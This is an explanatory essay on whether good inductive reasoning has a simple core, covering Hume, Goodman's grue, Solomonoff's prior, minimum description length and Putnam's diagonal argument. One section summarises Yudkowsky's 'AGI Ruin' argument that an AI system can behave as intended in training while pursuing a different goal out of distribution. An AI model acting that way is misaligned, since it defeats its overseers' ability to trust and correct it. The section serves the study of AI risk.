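# Does good inductive reasoning have a simple core that generalizes?

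## The claim that good inductive reasoning has a simple core

Inductive reasoning, or induction, is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. A doctor predicts how a patient will respond to a drug from how earlier patients responded, and a geologist dates a layer of rock by comparing its fossils with those in other layers. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about what makes such reasoning good, and mathematicians and computer scientists have offered formal answers since the 1960s. Some of these researchers hold that one short principle, roughly "prefer short explanations", is enough for every subject. Others hold that every successful reasoner relies on assumptions about the subject at hand.

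In 1705 Edmond Halley noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed nearly the same path. He concluded that they were one comet and predicted that it would return in 1758, which it did. Halley could do this even though humans did not evolve to predict comets. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* points out that human brains can also do category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics), and that they evolved under "literally zero selection pressure" to do either that or astrophysics. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares similarly observes that humanity reached the Moon without first going through many generations of selection for skill at rocket engineering.

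The brain may contain a general method for finding patterns. It would have evolved for tracking animals and judging rivals, and it would work on comets because comets have patterns too. Alternatively, an astronomer may combine many older skills, such as a sense of space, a feel for how thrown objects move and an ability to count, with techniques that earlier astronomers wrote down. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, described some ingredients of this second view in an interview, Filan's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. He said that scientists rely heavily on pattern recognition and carry metaphors and intuitions from one field into another, while cultural evolution spreads human intelligence over many people. A mind with a general method should be able to master almost any field that has patterns in it, whereas the success of a mind with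 only many separate skills would depend on whether they happened to fit the new field.

### Why every learner needs a preference

Halley assumed that the comet would go on moving as it had moved before. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume asked what could justify such an assumption. Logic cannot, because there is no contradiction in a comet vanishing halfway round its orbit. Appealing to experience already relies on induction, because it infers that nature will stay regular from the fact that it has been regular so far. Any defence of induction therefore seems to use induction, and Hume concluded that habit, rather than argument, leads people to expect the future to resemble the past.

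Philosophers have proposed many replies to Hume's problem of induction but haven't agreed on any of them. The claim that induction has a simple core is more modest than these replies. Its defenders can grant that nobody can justify induction without assumptions and still hold that, if induction works at all, one compact principle describes how it works.

Nelson Goodman found a further difficulty, which remains even if we assume that nature is regular. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) he invented the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, say the first day of 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald that anyone has examined is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first implies that an emerald dug up in 2101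 will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

Goodman argued that which words seem simple depends on the language one starts with. To us, "green" seems simple and "grue" seems contrived because its definition includes a date, which would explain why nobody expects blue emeralds. But people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before 2100 and green otherwise) would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise", so to them "green" would be the word with a date in its definition. Goodman's own solution was to prefer words that people have already used successfully in past predictions, so the preference depends on history. Anyone who appeals to simplicity instead has to say which language to measure it in.

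So the data fit more than one generalization, and choosing between them requires something besides the data. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made this point precise for machines in a 1980 technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. A *learner*, here, is anything that takes data and returns predictions about unseen cases, such as Halley or a spam filter. Mitchell defined bias, as quoted in Gordon and desJardins's survey of the subject, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the data. He argued that a learner without bias can never generalize beyond the cases it has already seen.

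The argument depends on counting the rules that fit the evidence. Suppose a forager sorts mushrooms by whether they have a red cap, a ring on the stem and a smell of almonds. These three features allow 2³ = 8 kinds of mushroom, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules that label every kind either edible or poisonous. If the forager gets reliable reports about five of the kinds, 2³ = 8 rules still fit, one for each way of labelling the other three. For each of those three kinds, four of the remaining rules label it edible and four label it poisonous. In general, with *n* kinds and reports on *k* of them, 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ rules fit, and they split evenly over every unreported kind. A forager who favours none of these rules over the others therefore cannot predict anything beyond the reports.

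*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner favour one generalization over others that fit the data equally well. A *prior* can express this bias explicitly, as the weights a learner gives to hypotheses before it sees data. A forager who begins with equal weights on all 256 rules will always find "poisonous" and "edible" equally likely for a kind missing from the reports. One who puts most weight on rules that mention a single feature will avoid the remaining red caps if every red-capped kind in the reports was poisonous and every other kind edible. Bias does not require explicit weights. A program that can only draw straight lines through its data has a strong bias because it cannot express any other pattern.

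Mitchell's result rules out a learner with no preferences, but nobody in the dispute defends such a learner, so the result does not settle whether good inductive reasoning has a simple core. The two sides disagree about whether a single preference could work for mushrooms, comets and emeralds alike, or whether each subject needs its own.

### Three tests

A simple core is a compact principle that, given data, is enough for good inference in very different domains. It has to be *compact*, meaning that someone can state it briefly, *sufficient*, meaning that it supports good inference without much knowledge of the particular domain, and *attainable*, meaning that real learners can acquire it or come close to it. A principle can have one of these properties without the others, but people who argue about simple cores often establish one and assume the rest.

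The rule "Expect the future to resemble the past" is short, and children can follow it, but it is not sufficient for good inductive reasoning. The future could resemble the past by containing more green emeralds or more grue ones, and the rule gives no way to choose between them.

Suppose neuroscientists discovered that the human ability to take up new sciences depends on several hundred separate mechanisms, all of them necessary. Judging by Halley and his successors, the full set would be sufficient, and humans would have attained it, but it could not be stated briefly. Human success in new fields is therefore good evidence that something sufficient and attainable exists, but much weaker evidence that it is compact.

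The best-known formal candidate for a simple core is Solomonoff's prior, a rule from the 1960s that gives an explanation more weight the shorter the computer program that expresses it. The rule fits in a few lines, and its defenders have theorems showing how much it can do, but no computer can calculate it exactly. Whether real learners come close enough to it is a separate question.

### Yudkowsky's argument

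The claim is especially important in debates about AI safety because of an argument Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 2022. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. His essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" lists reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Items 21 and 22 concern the simple core.

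The argument compares how far two properties of an AI system carry over to new situations. Its *capabilities* are what it can do. Its *alignment* is the property of pursuing what its designers or users intend. A situation is *out of distribution* if it comes from a different source than the system's training data. Yudkowsky's argument has the following premises and conclusion.

1. The environments in which intelligence operates are highly structured. Their parts follow shared regularities instead of varying at random.
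2. One relatively simple core structure exploits such regularities in general. This is why complicated cognitive machines work, and why general intelligence exists at all instead of a lot of unrelated special-purpose solutions.
3. An optimization process that pushes a system hard enough towards good performance finds this structure. Natural selection is one such process, and the training of neural networks is another.
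4. There is no comparable simple core of alignment, and in particular none that training would find easily.
5. Therefore, once a system's capabilities start to generalize far out of distribution, they generalize further than its alignment does.

In item 21, Yudkowsky describes the mechanism behind premise 3. He thinks there is something like a single answer to the questions of what the environment is like, how to find out about it, and which actions will affect it. Reality "hits back" at a wrong belief because the belief leads to wrong predictions, and at a faulty way of forming beliefs because it leads to many of them. Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Each wrong prediction can therefore be used to correct the belief or method that produced it, and the corrections fit together with everything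 else the network has learned about prediction.

The third of those questions is about action, so the core Yudkowsky has in mind covers planning as well as induction. In item 22, he says only that the structure is simple and that it relates "generically to low-entropy high-structure environments". He does not write it down, and the argument does not require that anyone be able to, because if premise 3 holds, training can install the core in a system whose designers could not describe it.

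Premise 4 depends on the idea that a system can behave exactly as its designers wish in every training case while pursuing a goal that differs from theirs in other cases. Such a goal is related to the intended one as grue is to green. Yudkowsky holds that a simple structure and failed predictions together steer a learner's beliefs towards the generalization that will hold up, but he thinks nothing comparable steers its goals. His example is human evolution, in which one long process of selection for reproductive success produced a species that could land on the Moon and no longer cared much about maximizing its number of descendants.

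Soares describes the same asymmetry using the image of an "attractor well" for good capabilities, which systems slide into from many starting points. He argues that very different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, and that those lessons rest on a simple logical structure, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie every fact about combining and dividing bags of apples. The system's goal is a "free parameter" of the well, meaning that it can take any value without making the slide less likely. A system also does not need to slide very far to become formidable. By Soares's account, humans are much better than chimpanzees at an enormous range of skills without being especially lawful reasoners in an absolute sense. He mentions an objection he often hears, that the invention of culture explains the human lead over other species, but does not argue against it there.

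In terms of the three tests, premise 2 asserts compactness and sufficiency, and premise 3 asserts attainability. The conclusion compares capabilities with alignment, so it depends on claims about both. If capabilities were many separate skills, each tied to its own domain, the argument would give no reason to expect them to generalize further than alignment. It would also give no reason if training could find a core of values as readily as it finds the core of prediction.

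Yudkowsky did not always accept premise 2. In an early work on AI design, he wrote that intelligence was the expression of "a complex set of principles" and denied that a simple principle lay behind it.

### Momentum and fitness

Several years before "AGI Ruin", Ngo named the outlook that makes premise 2 seem natural "realism about rationality". The wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, which maps the ensuing debate, dates the phrase to September 2018. Ngo explained the outlook by contrasting momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in an exact equation and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but none of them can write down a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Ngo thought this was more than a gap in present knowledge, because an organism's fitness depends on practically everything about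 its genes, its body and its surroundings. Realists about rationality think reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum, whereas Ngo suspected that they were more like fitness.

He was suspicious mainly because every known example of intelligence is messy, including human brains, animal brains and neural networks. He conceded that astrophysics is evidence against his view, because it shows that messy human intelligence can generalize to domains it never evolved to handle, but he thought this evidence was weak. Animals can also be fit in environments that are new to their species, as rats are in cities, and nobody concludes from this that fitness must have a neat formula.

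Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning, replied in the discussion of Ngo's essay that he should look for simplicity in a theory of all possible minds rather than in the human brain. She compared the brain to Africa. People don't expect a simple equation for Africa's coastline, because Africa is one arbitrary continent among all the continents on all planets, but they do expect a fairly simple theory of how planets form continents. She added that reasoning is more fundamental than physics, because people need it to discover physics, and that this makes it a better place to expect a simple theory. Ngo was not persuaded by this last step, because mathematics allows people to analyse noughts and crosses but is far more complicated than the game.

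Another participant worried that efficient methods may have to be complex. The schoolbook method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers is short and takes about *n*³ steps. A method that takes about *n*²·⁸ steps is longer, and one that takes about *n*²·⁴ is much longer still. If learning is like this, there may be a compact method that is hopelessly slow and a fast one that no one could state compactly, so that no single method passes all three tests. Kosoy thought that a simple theory was still possible in that case, since it might explain how a learner's power depends on its program length and computing time. But that would be a simple theory about learners, not the simple structure inside them that premise 2 requires.

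Abram Demski, then a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, objected to the contrast. He placed his and his colleagues' views nearer to the fitness end, but said the difference mattered little. Biologists have no formula for the fitness of a given animal, yet they would be much worse off without the theory of evolution, which explains why so many different animals resemble each other. Demski wanted a similar theory for rational agents.

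He has a point about research priorities, and his comparison also shows that a principle can be compact without being exact. Natural selection takes only a sentence or two to state, and it applies to every living thing. But the comparison helps a defender of premise 2 less, because a biologist who knows the principle still has to study a given island to learn which beak will do best there. If the theory of good reasoning resembles the theory of evolution this closely, it is compact but not sufficient.

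Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, proposed a more precise version of the disagreement, and Demski accepted it. Engineers can build a search engine on top of logic gates, with many layers of design in between, because each layer behaves almost exactly as the one above it requires. Theories that make only rough predictions support one further layer at most. Shah asked whether any theory of rationality would be precise enough to build on, and guessed that none would. Even if he is right, a core could exist and training could find it, because his question is about what human designers could do with a theory of the core.

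In the same exchange, Ngo restated his position, separating the question of how lawlike the workings of intelligence are from the question of whether intelligence has a well-defined limit, a "perfect rationality" that better and better reasoners approach. He mainly doubted the limit. He argued that fitness may be a useful concept, but "perfect fitness" makes no sense, and the same might be true of perfect rationality. Talking to Filan in 2022, he compared studying AGI through idealized reasoners to designing a train by asking what happens as it approaches the speed of light. He said he agreed with Yudkowsky about extremely intelligent systems more than their public debate suggested, but questioned whether the same abstractions would hold for systems only somewhat more capable than humans. In that debate, Ngo had argued that the messiness of the real world tends to make events differ from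 what high-level abstractions predict. Yudkowsky agreed that the world is messy but still defended good abstractions.

Ngo's position has since changed dramatically, by his own account. In a comment on Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), an essay about the mathematical study of agents, he endorsed something very close to realism about rationality, the view he once criticized. He added that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. The change brings him closer to Yudkowsky's premise about reasoning but seems to take him further from the premise that values have no core of their own.

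## The case for one universal rule: Solomonoff's prior and minimum description length

Solomonoff's prior has an exact definition, unlike the core in Yudkowsky's argument. Ray Solomonoff, a former student of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, published it in 1964. Mathematicians and computer scientists including Leonid Levin, Jorma Rissanen, Ming Li, Paul Vitányi and Marcus Hutter later developed it into the most complete formal case that one rule is enough for all inductive reasoning.

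Solomonoff's rule reconciles two old pieces of advice. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that agrees with the observations, while William of Ockham, the namesake of Occam's razor, advised keeping only the simplest. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) traces the history of both ideas. Solomonoff's rule keeps every hypothesis that a computer program can express, but gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It then applies Bayes's rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened. Hypotheses that predict well therefore gain weight relative to the others.

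### Simplicity as program length

Goodman's question was which language to measure simplicity in, and Solomonoff's answer was a general-purpose programming language. Grünwald illustrates the idea in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* with three sequences of 10,000 binary digits, or bits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program that prints it is much shorter than one that contains the whole sequence. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, in no particular order. A code that uses this imbalance can shrink it to roughly 7,200 bits, which is still much longer than the one-line program for the first sequence.

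The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object *x*, written K(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that outputs *x*:

K(*x*) = min { length(*p*) : U(*p*) = *x* }

Here U is a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and U(*p*) is its output when it runs the program *p*. Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this measure independently in the 1960s. The measure also applies to hypotheses. If a hypothesis μ assigns probabilities to possible observations, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that calculates them.

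An object's complexity depends on the programming language used to measure it. But for any two general-purpose languages, some program translates one into the other, so the object's complexity in one language exceeds its complexity in the other by at most the length of the translator, which is the same for every object. This result, the invariance theorem, is the defenders' main reply to Goodman, though critics doubt that it is enough. In ordinary programming languages, a program that prints "green" forever is shorter than one that prints "green" until 2100 and "blue" afterwards, because the second has to contain the date.

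### The universal prior

Imagine that someone writes a program by tossing a fair coin for every bit. Any particular program of 10 bits will come up with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, and any particular program of 20 bits with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The *universal prior* of a sequence *x*, written M(*x*), is the probability that a computer running such a random program will produce output that begins with *x*:

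M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−length(*p*)), summed over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*

To avoid counting the same program repeatedly, the sum leaves out any program that would still output *x* without its last bit.

Rathmanner and Hutter derive the definition's preference for short programs from indifference among programs of equal length. Suppose that all programs of exactly 100 bits are equally likely. If a program needs only 60 bits, the other 40 can take any value without changing what it does, so 2⁴⁰ of the 100-bit programs behave the same way. A program that needs 90 bits has only 2¹⁰ such versions, so the shorter program gets 2³⁰ times as much weight. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a fundamental justification of Occam's razor. The argument assumes that programs of equal length deserve equal weight, which someone who doubts that program length is the right measure need not accept.

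Any learner who keeps infinitely many hypotheses has to favour some of them, because the weights can add up to no more than 1 and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Solomonoff's scheme can also be written as a weighted list of every computable hypothesis, including those that predict only probabilities, where each hypothesis μ has weight 2^(−K(μ)). Levin made the theory rigorous around 1970, and mathematicians have since proved that this version agrees with the coin-tossing version up to a constant factor.

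### How the prior makes predictions

A learner predicts with M by conditioning, which means considering only the possibilities that agree with the data so far. If *x*1 stands for the sequence *x* followed by a 1, the probability that the next bit is 1 is

M(1 | *x*) = M(*x*1) / M(*x*)

In other words, the learner discards every program whose output conflicts with *x*, and then works out what share of the remaining weight belongs to programs that print 1 next. (Some programs print *x* and then nothing more. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, therefore divides by M(*x*0) + M(*x*1), so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to one.)

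Suppose the data are 0101010101 and only two of the remaining programs have appreciable weight. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 15 bits long, prints 01 five times and then prints only 1s. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹⁵, a ratio of 32 to 1, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 32/33, or about 97%. If the next bit is 0, the second program is ruled out.

Rathmanner and Hutter calculate the probability that a run of *n* 1s, which might stand for *n* black ravens or *n* sunrises, is followed by a 0. It is 2^(−K(*n*)), up to a constant factor, because a program that breaks the pattern at that point has to specify *n*. The grue hypothesis likewise has to specify when the colour changes. Because 1,000,000 has a shorter description than 982,093, an exception is more probable after exactly 1,000,000 observations than after 982,093. Rathmanner and Hutter admit that this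 may look absurd, but point out that both probabilities are almost negligible.

### Why no computable rival can do much better

The strongest argument for the universal prior is a guarantee about its performance, measured by *log loss*. If a forecaster gives probability *q* to what then happens, the loss is −log₂ *q* bits. The loss is zero when *q* is 100%, 1 bit when it is 50%, about 6.6 bits when it is 1%, and infinite when it is 0%.

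The probability that a forecaster gives to a whole sequence *x* is the product of the probabilities it gives to each successive outcome. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the forecaster's total loss on *x* is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the whole sequence.

Now take a list of hypotheses μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, and give each hypothesis *i* a positive weight w(*i*), so that the weights add up to at most 1. A *mixture* is a forecaster that averages the hypotheses according to these weights. The probability that it gives to *x* is

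ξ(*x*) = w(1)μ₁(*x*) + w(2)μ₂(*x*) + w(3)μ₃(*x*) + …

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. For every hypothesis *i*, therefore,

ξ(*x*) ≥ w(*i*) μᵢ(*x*)

Taking −log₂ of both sides reverses the inequality:

−log₂ ξ(*x*) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(*x*) + (−log₂ w(*i*))

The left side is the mixture's total loss, and the first term on the right is hypothesis *i*'s total loss. *Regret* is a learner's extra loss compared with a stated alternative, so the mixture's regret against hypothesis *i* is at most −log₂ w(*i*) bits. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives this proof and stresses that the bound holds on every sequence.

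A hypothesis that starts with a weight of 2⁻²⁰, slightly less than one in a million, can do better than the mixture by at most 20 bits in total, because −log₂ 2⁻²⁰ = 20. That averages to at most 0.02 bits per prediction over 1,000 predictions and 0.00002 over a million. If the hypothesis predicts every outcome with certainty and is always right, the mixture can give the actual outcome a probability of one half or less at most 20 times. Each time, updating divides the hypothesis's share of the weight by that probability, so the share at least doubles, and it can double only 20 times before it reaches 1.

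With Solomonoff's weights, −log₂ w(*i*) is K(μᵢ), so the mixture's regret against any computable forecaster is at most the length of that forecaster's shortest program. If a meteorologist's entire method fits into a program of 5,000 bits, her predictions could never beat the mixture's by more than 5,000 bits in total. The same limit would apply to a stock trader or a geneticist with a program of that length. The bound strongly supports sufficiency because the mixture would need no knowledge of meteorology, finance or genetics at the start.

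The proof does not assume that nature is regular, or even that the data come from any computable process. Nor does it show that the mixture will predict well, since no method can predict the tosses of a fair coin well. Sterkenburg compares this reasoning to that of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody could prove that induction works and tried instead to show that it works if any method does. The proof holds for any positive weights, whether or not they favour short programs. Program length matters because it determines which rivals the mixture can match quickly.

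### When the data come from a computable source

A stronger conclusion follows if some computable process generates the data. Let μ give the true probabilities of that process. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the predictions of the mixture converge on the true ones, and Hutter states the bound as follows for sequences of bits:

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

The error at each step is the difference between the mixture's probability of a 0 and the true probability. The total covers every step of an infinite sequence, and the bound holds up to an additive constant that depends on the choice of universal computer.

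This bound follows from the regret bound in two steps. First, the expected regret against μ is at most K(μ) bits, or K(μ) × ln 2 in natural-logarithm units. Second, by a standard inequality, the expected regret at each step, in these units, is at least twice the squared error at that step. Dividing by two gives the result.

If the true source has a complexity of 1,000 bits, the total expected squared error is at most about 347, ignoring the constant. Each prediction wrong by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to that total, so the expected number of such predictions is below 35,000, even if the sequence never ends. We can't tell from the bound when they will occur.

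Hutter's theorems limit how many wrong guesses Solomonoff's method can make. If a forecaster who knows the true source makes only finitely many errors, so does Solomonoff's method. This covers every sequence fully determined by a computable rule. If the informed forecaster keeps making errors, the number of extra errors Solomonoff's method makes grows no faster than the square root of the forecaster's total. For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, the limit is about 1,250 extra errors (12%) when the informed forecaster has made 10,000, and about 11,800 (1.2%) when the forecaster has made a million.

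Rathmanner and Hutter call the computability of the source a very weak assumption, because scientific models consist of precise rules, possibly probabilistic, that a computer can follow. Sterkenburg replies that it is still an assumption about the world, and a hard one to evaluate. But it is much weaker than the assumptions behind most scientific methods, which limit the possibilities to, say, straight lines or a few kinds of curve.

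Hume's difficulty was that induction seems to presuppose that the future resembles the past. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that Solomonoff's method does not presuppose this, and support the claim with a bound that Alexey Chernov, Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proved in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*. It limits future errors in terms of K(μ | *x*), the length of the shortest program for the source μ when the program can use the data *x* seen so far, and a small term for the number of observations. Suppose the data are a detailed million-bit image repeated forever. At the start, the limit on errors is on the order of a million. After one full copy it is tiny, because a short program can reproduce the image from the data. If the source is about to switch to something unrelated, the past data help little in describing what comes next, and the limit stays high. The bound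 is therefore smaller when the future resembles the past, but it holds even when the future does not.

The rule can use background knowledge in the same way. A learner can put everything it already knows in front of the new data, or measure the complexity of each hypothesis relative to that knowledge. Rathmanner and Hutter consider the two methods nearly equivalent. On this account, an expert's knowledge of a domain is more data for the one rule, so no domain needs its own rule.

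### Minimum description length

No computer can run Solomonoff's method exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every object. In 1978 Rissanen proposed a related but practical principle, *minimum description length* (MDL). Chris Wallace and David Boulton had published a similar method ten years earlier. *Applying MDL to Learning Best Model Granularity* describes Rissanen's principle as Solomonoff's idea with a good computable approximation in place of the universal prior.

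Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, a learner chooses the hypothesis that lets hypothesis and data together be encoded in the fewest bits. The earliest form of MDL uses a *two-part code*. The first part describes the hypothesis H in L(H) bits, and the second uses H to describe the data D in L(D | H) bits. The learner chooses the hypothesis with the smallest total, L(H) + L(D | H).

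Grünwald's standard example is fitting a curve to points on a graph. A straight line takes few bits to describe, but if it misses most of the points, the second part of the description has to list large corrections. A curve with as many adjustable numbers as points can pass through all of them. It needs no corrections but takes many bits to describe. It also tends to predict new points badly, because it has followed the accidental scatter of the old ones. Statisticians call this overfitting. A fairly simple curve with small errors usually gives the shortest total description.

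Probabilities determine the length of the second part. In an efficient code, an outcome with probability *q* takes about −log₂ *q* bits, so more common outcomes have shorter codewords. The quantity −log₂ *q* is also the log loss, so a hypothesis that predicts the data well also compresses them well.

### A worked example

Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and gets 700 heads. The fair-coin hypothesis gives each outcome a probability of one half, so each toss takes 1 bit to encode and the whole record takes 1,000 bits. The hypothesis has no adjustable number, so there is nothing else to describe.

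The biased-coin hypothesis has to state how biased the coin is. A simple way to do this is to state the number of heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1,000. Picking out one of 1,001 possibilities takes log₂ 1,001 ≈ 10.0 bits. With a 70% chance of heads, each head takes −log₂ 0.7 ≈ 0.515 bits and each tail takes −log₂ 0.3 ≈ 1.737 bits. The record then takes

700 × 0.5146 + 300 × 1.7370 ≈ 360.2 + 521.1 = 881.3 bits

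The total is 891.3 bits, so the biased coin wins by almost 109 bits. (Stating which of the two hypotheses is in use would add 1 bit to both totals.)

This code describes the bias more precisely than it needs to. Grünwald explains that the best precision for *n* tosses is roughly 1/√*n*, which is about 1/32 here. Choosing among 32 evenly spaced values takes 5 bits. The nearest value to 0.7 is 22/32, or 0.6875, which fits slightly worse, so the number of bits needed to encode the tosses rises to 881.8. The total falls to 886.8 bits.

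If there had been 510 heads, the bias would have saved only 0.3 bits on the tosses and taken 10 bits to state, so the fair coin would have given the shorter description. With the first biased-coin code, the biased coin gives the shorter description from 559 heads. The code lengths determine this threshold of significance, so nobody has to choose one. The same method applies to the extreme hypothesis that the coin was bound to land in exactly the order observed. Under that hypothesis the tosses need no bits, but stating it takes 1,000, so it saves nothing over the fair coin.

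A single hypothesis fixes a code, but a family of them, such as all possible biases, does not, as *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out. Two-part codes solve this problem by naming one member of the family. *Prequential codes*, which Rissanen introduced into MDL in 1984, solve it by predicting each observation from the earlier ones. For coins, a natural method is Laplace's rule, which sets the probability of heads to

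(heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

Each outcome of the first toss has a probability of one half, so the toss takes 1 bit to encode. If it lands heads, the rule gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the second toss, so another head takes 0.58 bits and a tail takes 1.58. By the end, the predicted probability of heads is very close to 0.7. The sender never has to state the bias, because the receiver has already decoded the earlier tosses and can calculate the same predictions.

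Multiplying all 1,000 predictions together gives 700! × 300! / 1,001!, whatever the order of the tosses. The total length is −log₂ of that number, or 886.1 bits. This is 4.8 bits more than the sender and receiver would have needed if they had known the best bias beforehand, because they had to learn it from the tosses. Laplace's rule gives the same predictions as a mixture of all possible biases with equal weight on each, so the 4.8 bits are also that mixture's regret.

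| Code | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the tosses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Biased coin, exact number of heads | 10.0 | 881.3 | 891.3 |
| Biased coin, nearest 1/32 | 5.0 | 881.8 | 886.8 |
| Biased coin, prequential | 0 | 886.1 | 886.1 |
| The exact sequence as a hypothesis | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

### Must the world be simple?

Critics of Occam's razor often object that the world is complicated, so simple hypotheses are unlikely to be true. Grünwald, defending MDL, answers that the razor is a strategy for learning from limited data, not a claim that simple hypotheses are likely to be true, and that a strategy "cannot be true or false".

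He gives the example of data that follow the exponential curve *y* = eˣ, with some random noise, and a learner who considers only polynomials, which are sums of powers of *x*. No polynomial equals eˣ. With a few points, MDL will choose a simple polynomial, because the data are too sparse to determine a complicated one. As more points come in, it will choose polynomials with more terms, which get arbitrarily close to the true curve over any limited range. Preferring simplicity is a good policy throughout, even though every hypothesis the learner considers is false. Rissanen went further and argued that statisticians should look for regularities in the data rather than for a true distribution. In his view, a hypothesis is a way of describing some of those regularities.

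Rathmanner and Hutter present Solomonoff's prior as a claim about plausibility. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) is how strongly a reasoner should believe μ before seeing any evidence, so simpler hypotheses deserve more belief. The complaint about a complicated world applies much more directly to this reading. Its defenders can still appeal to the regret bound, which holds however one interprets the weights.

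MDL assumes little about the world, but someone has to choose the list of hypotheses it compares. Suppose that the 1,000 tosses had alternated perfectly between heads and tails. Neither coin hypothesis would have captured the pattern, and because half the tosses were heads, MDL would have selected the fair coin at 1,000 bits, even though a very short program could have printed the whole record. Grünwald accepts that practical MDL will always miss some regularities, and adds that knowledge of the domain can often guide the choice of descriptions. Relying on a chosen list makes MDL attainable, but it weakens the case that the compact rule is sufficient, because the result also depends on the judgment of whoever draws up the list.

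### What Rathmanner and Hutter claim

Compression has had some success as an all-purpose tool. By one definition, two objects are similar if having one of them greatly shortens the description of the other. Researchers estimate this with ordinary compression software in place of Kolmogorov complexity. Rathmanner and Hutter cite work by others that used this method to reconstruct the evolutionary tree of 24 mammals from DNA, draw a family tree of more than 50 languages, and sort music by composer. The formula's success in such different fields is striking, but its users chose the objects and the compressor, and grouping similar things is much easier than predicting new ones.

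Rathmanner and Hutter also argue that the universal prior succeeds where other general rules fail. Suppose there are a million ravens, and a learner starts by treating every possible number of black ones as equally likely. If the first 1,000 ravens it sees are all black, the probability that all million are black is 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.1%, which is far too low. This happens because the learner initially gave "all ravens are black" no more weight than "exactly 738,214 ravens are black". The universal prior gives "all ravens are black" far more weight because it is much shorter to state, and its probability approaches 1 as the learner sees more black ravens.

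Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that Solomonoff's method "solves the problem of inductive inference". Li and Vitányi, who wrote a standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, are more cautious. In a passage that Sterkenburg quotes, they say that it "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution". Rathmanner and Hutter explain their claim by comparing induction with deduction. People use logic to reason from axioms, though logic does not justify those axioms from nothing, and mathematicians can state practically all of mathematics within one set of axioms. They think induction works the same way, with Bayes's rule as the method for learning from data and the universal prior as a single starting point for every problem. This would not satisfy Hume, who asked for a justification that presupposes nothing.

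It would, however, satisfy someone who wanted to know whether a single learner could in principle master mushrooms, comets and emeralds. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that a specialized method may do better on a short sequence and that no computer can run the universal one, but they hold that Solomonoff created "a completely general theory of inductive inference", with a prior that can deal with any inductive problem. If they are right, general learning is possible, at least for a learner with unlimited computing power.

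## Objections to the universal rule and the replies

A universal method of induction is out of reach for real learners because their computing power is limited. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved this in 1963, a year before Solomonoff published his theory, while criticizing Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. Putnam thought that an inductive method should eventually detect every pattern a computer can generate, and that a computer should be able to carry it out. His proof shows that no method can meet both requirements.

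### Putnam's diagonal argument

Take any predictor that a computer can run, and call it *p*. The following procedure generates a sequence that *p* never learns:

1. Run *p* to find the probability it gives to the next bit being 1.
2. If that probability is below one half, make the next bit 1. Otherwise make it 0.
3. Add the bit to the data and go back to step 1.

The procedure is a computer program, so the sequence is a computable pattern. But *p* never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half, so its log loss is at least 1 bit at every step. A forecaster who runs the procedure predicts every bit with certainty and has no loss. After *n* bits, the regret of *p* against this forecaster is at least *n* bits, so it grows without limit. Sterkenburg gives this simpler version of Putnam's proof.

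The sequence that defeats a predictor can be very simple. In an example from *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022), *p* treats every bit as the toss of a fair coin, and the procedure prints only 0s. If *p* uses Laplace's rule, the procedure repeats 01 forever. A programmer could modify *p* to recognize either pattern, but the result would be a new program, and the procedure would generate a new sequence that defeats it.

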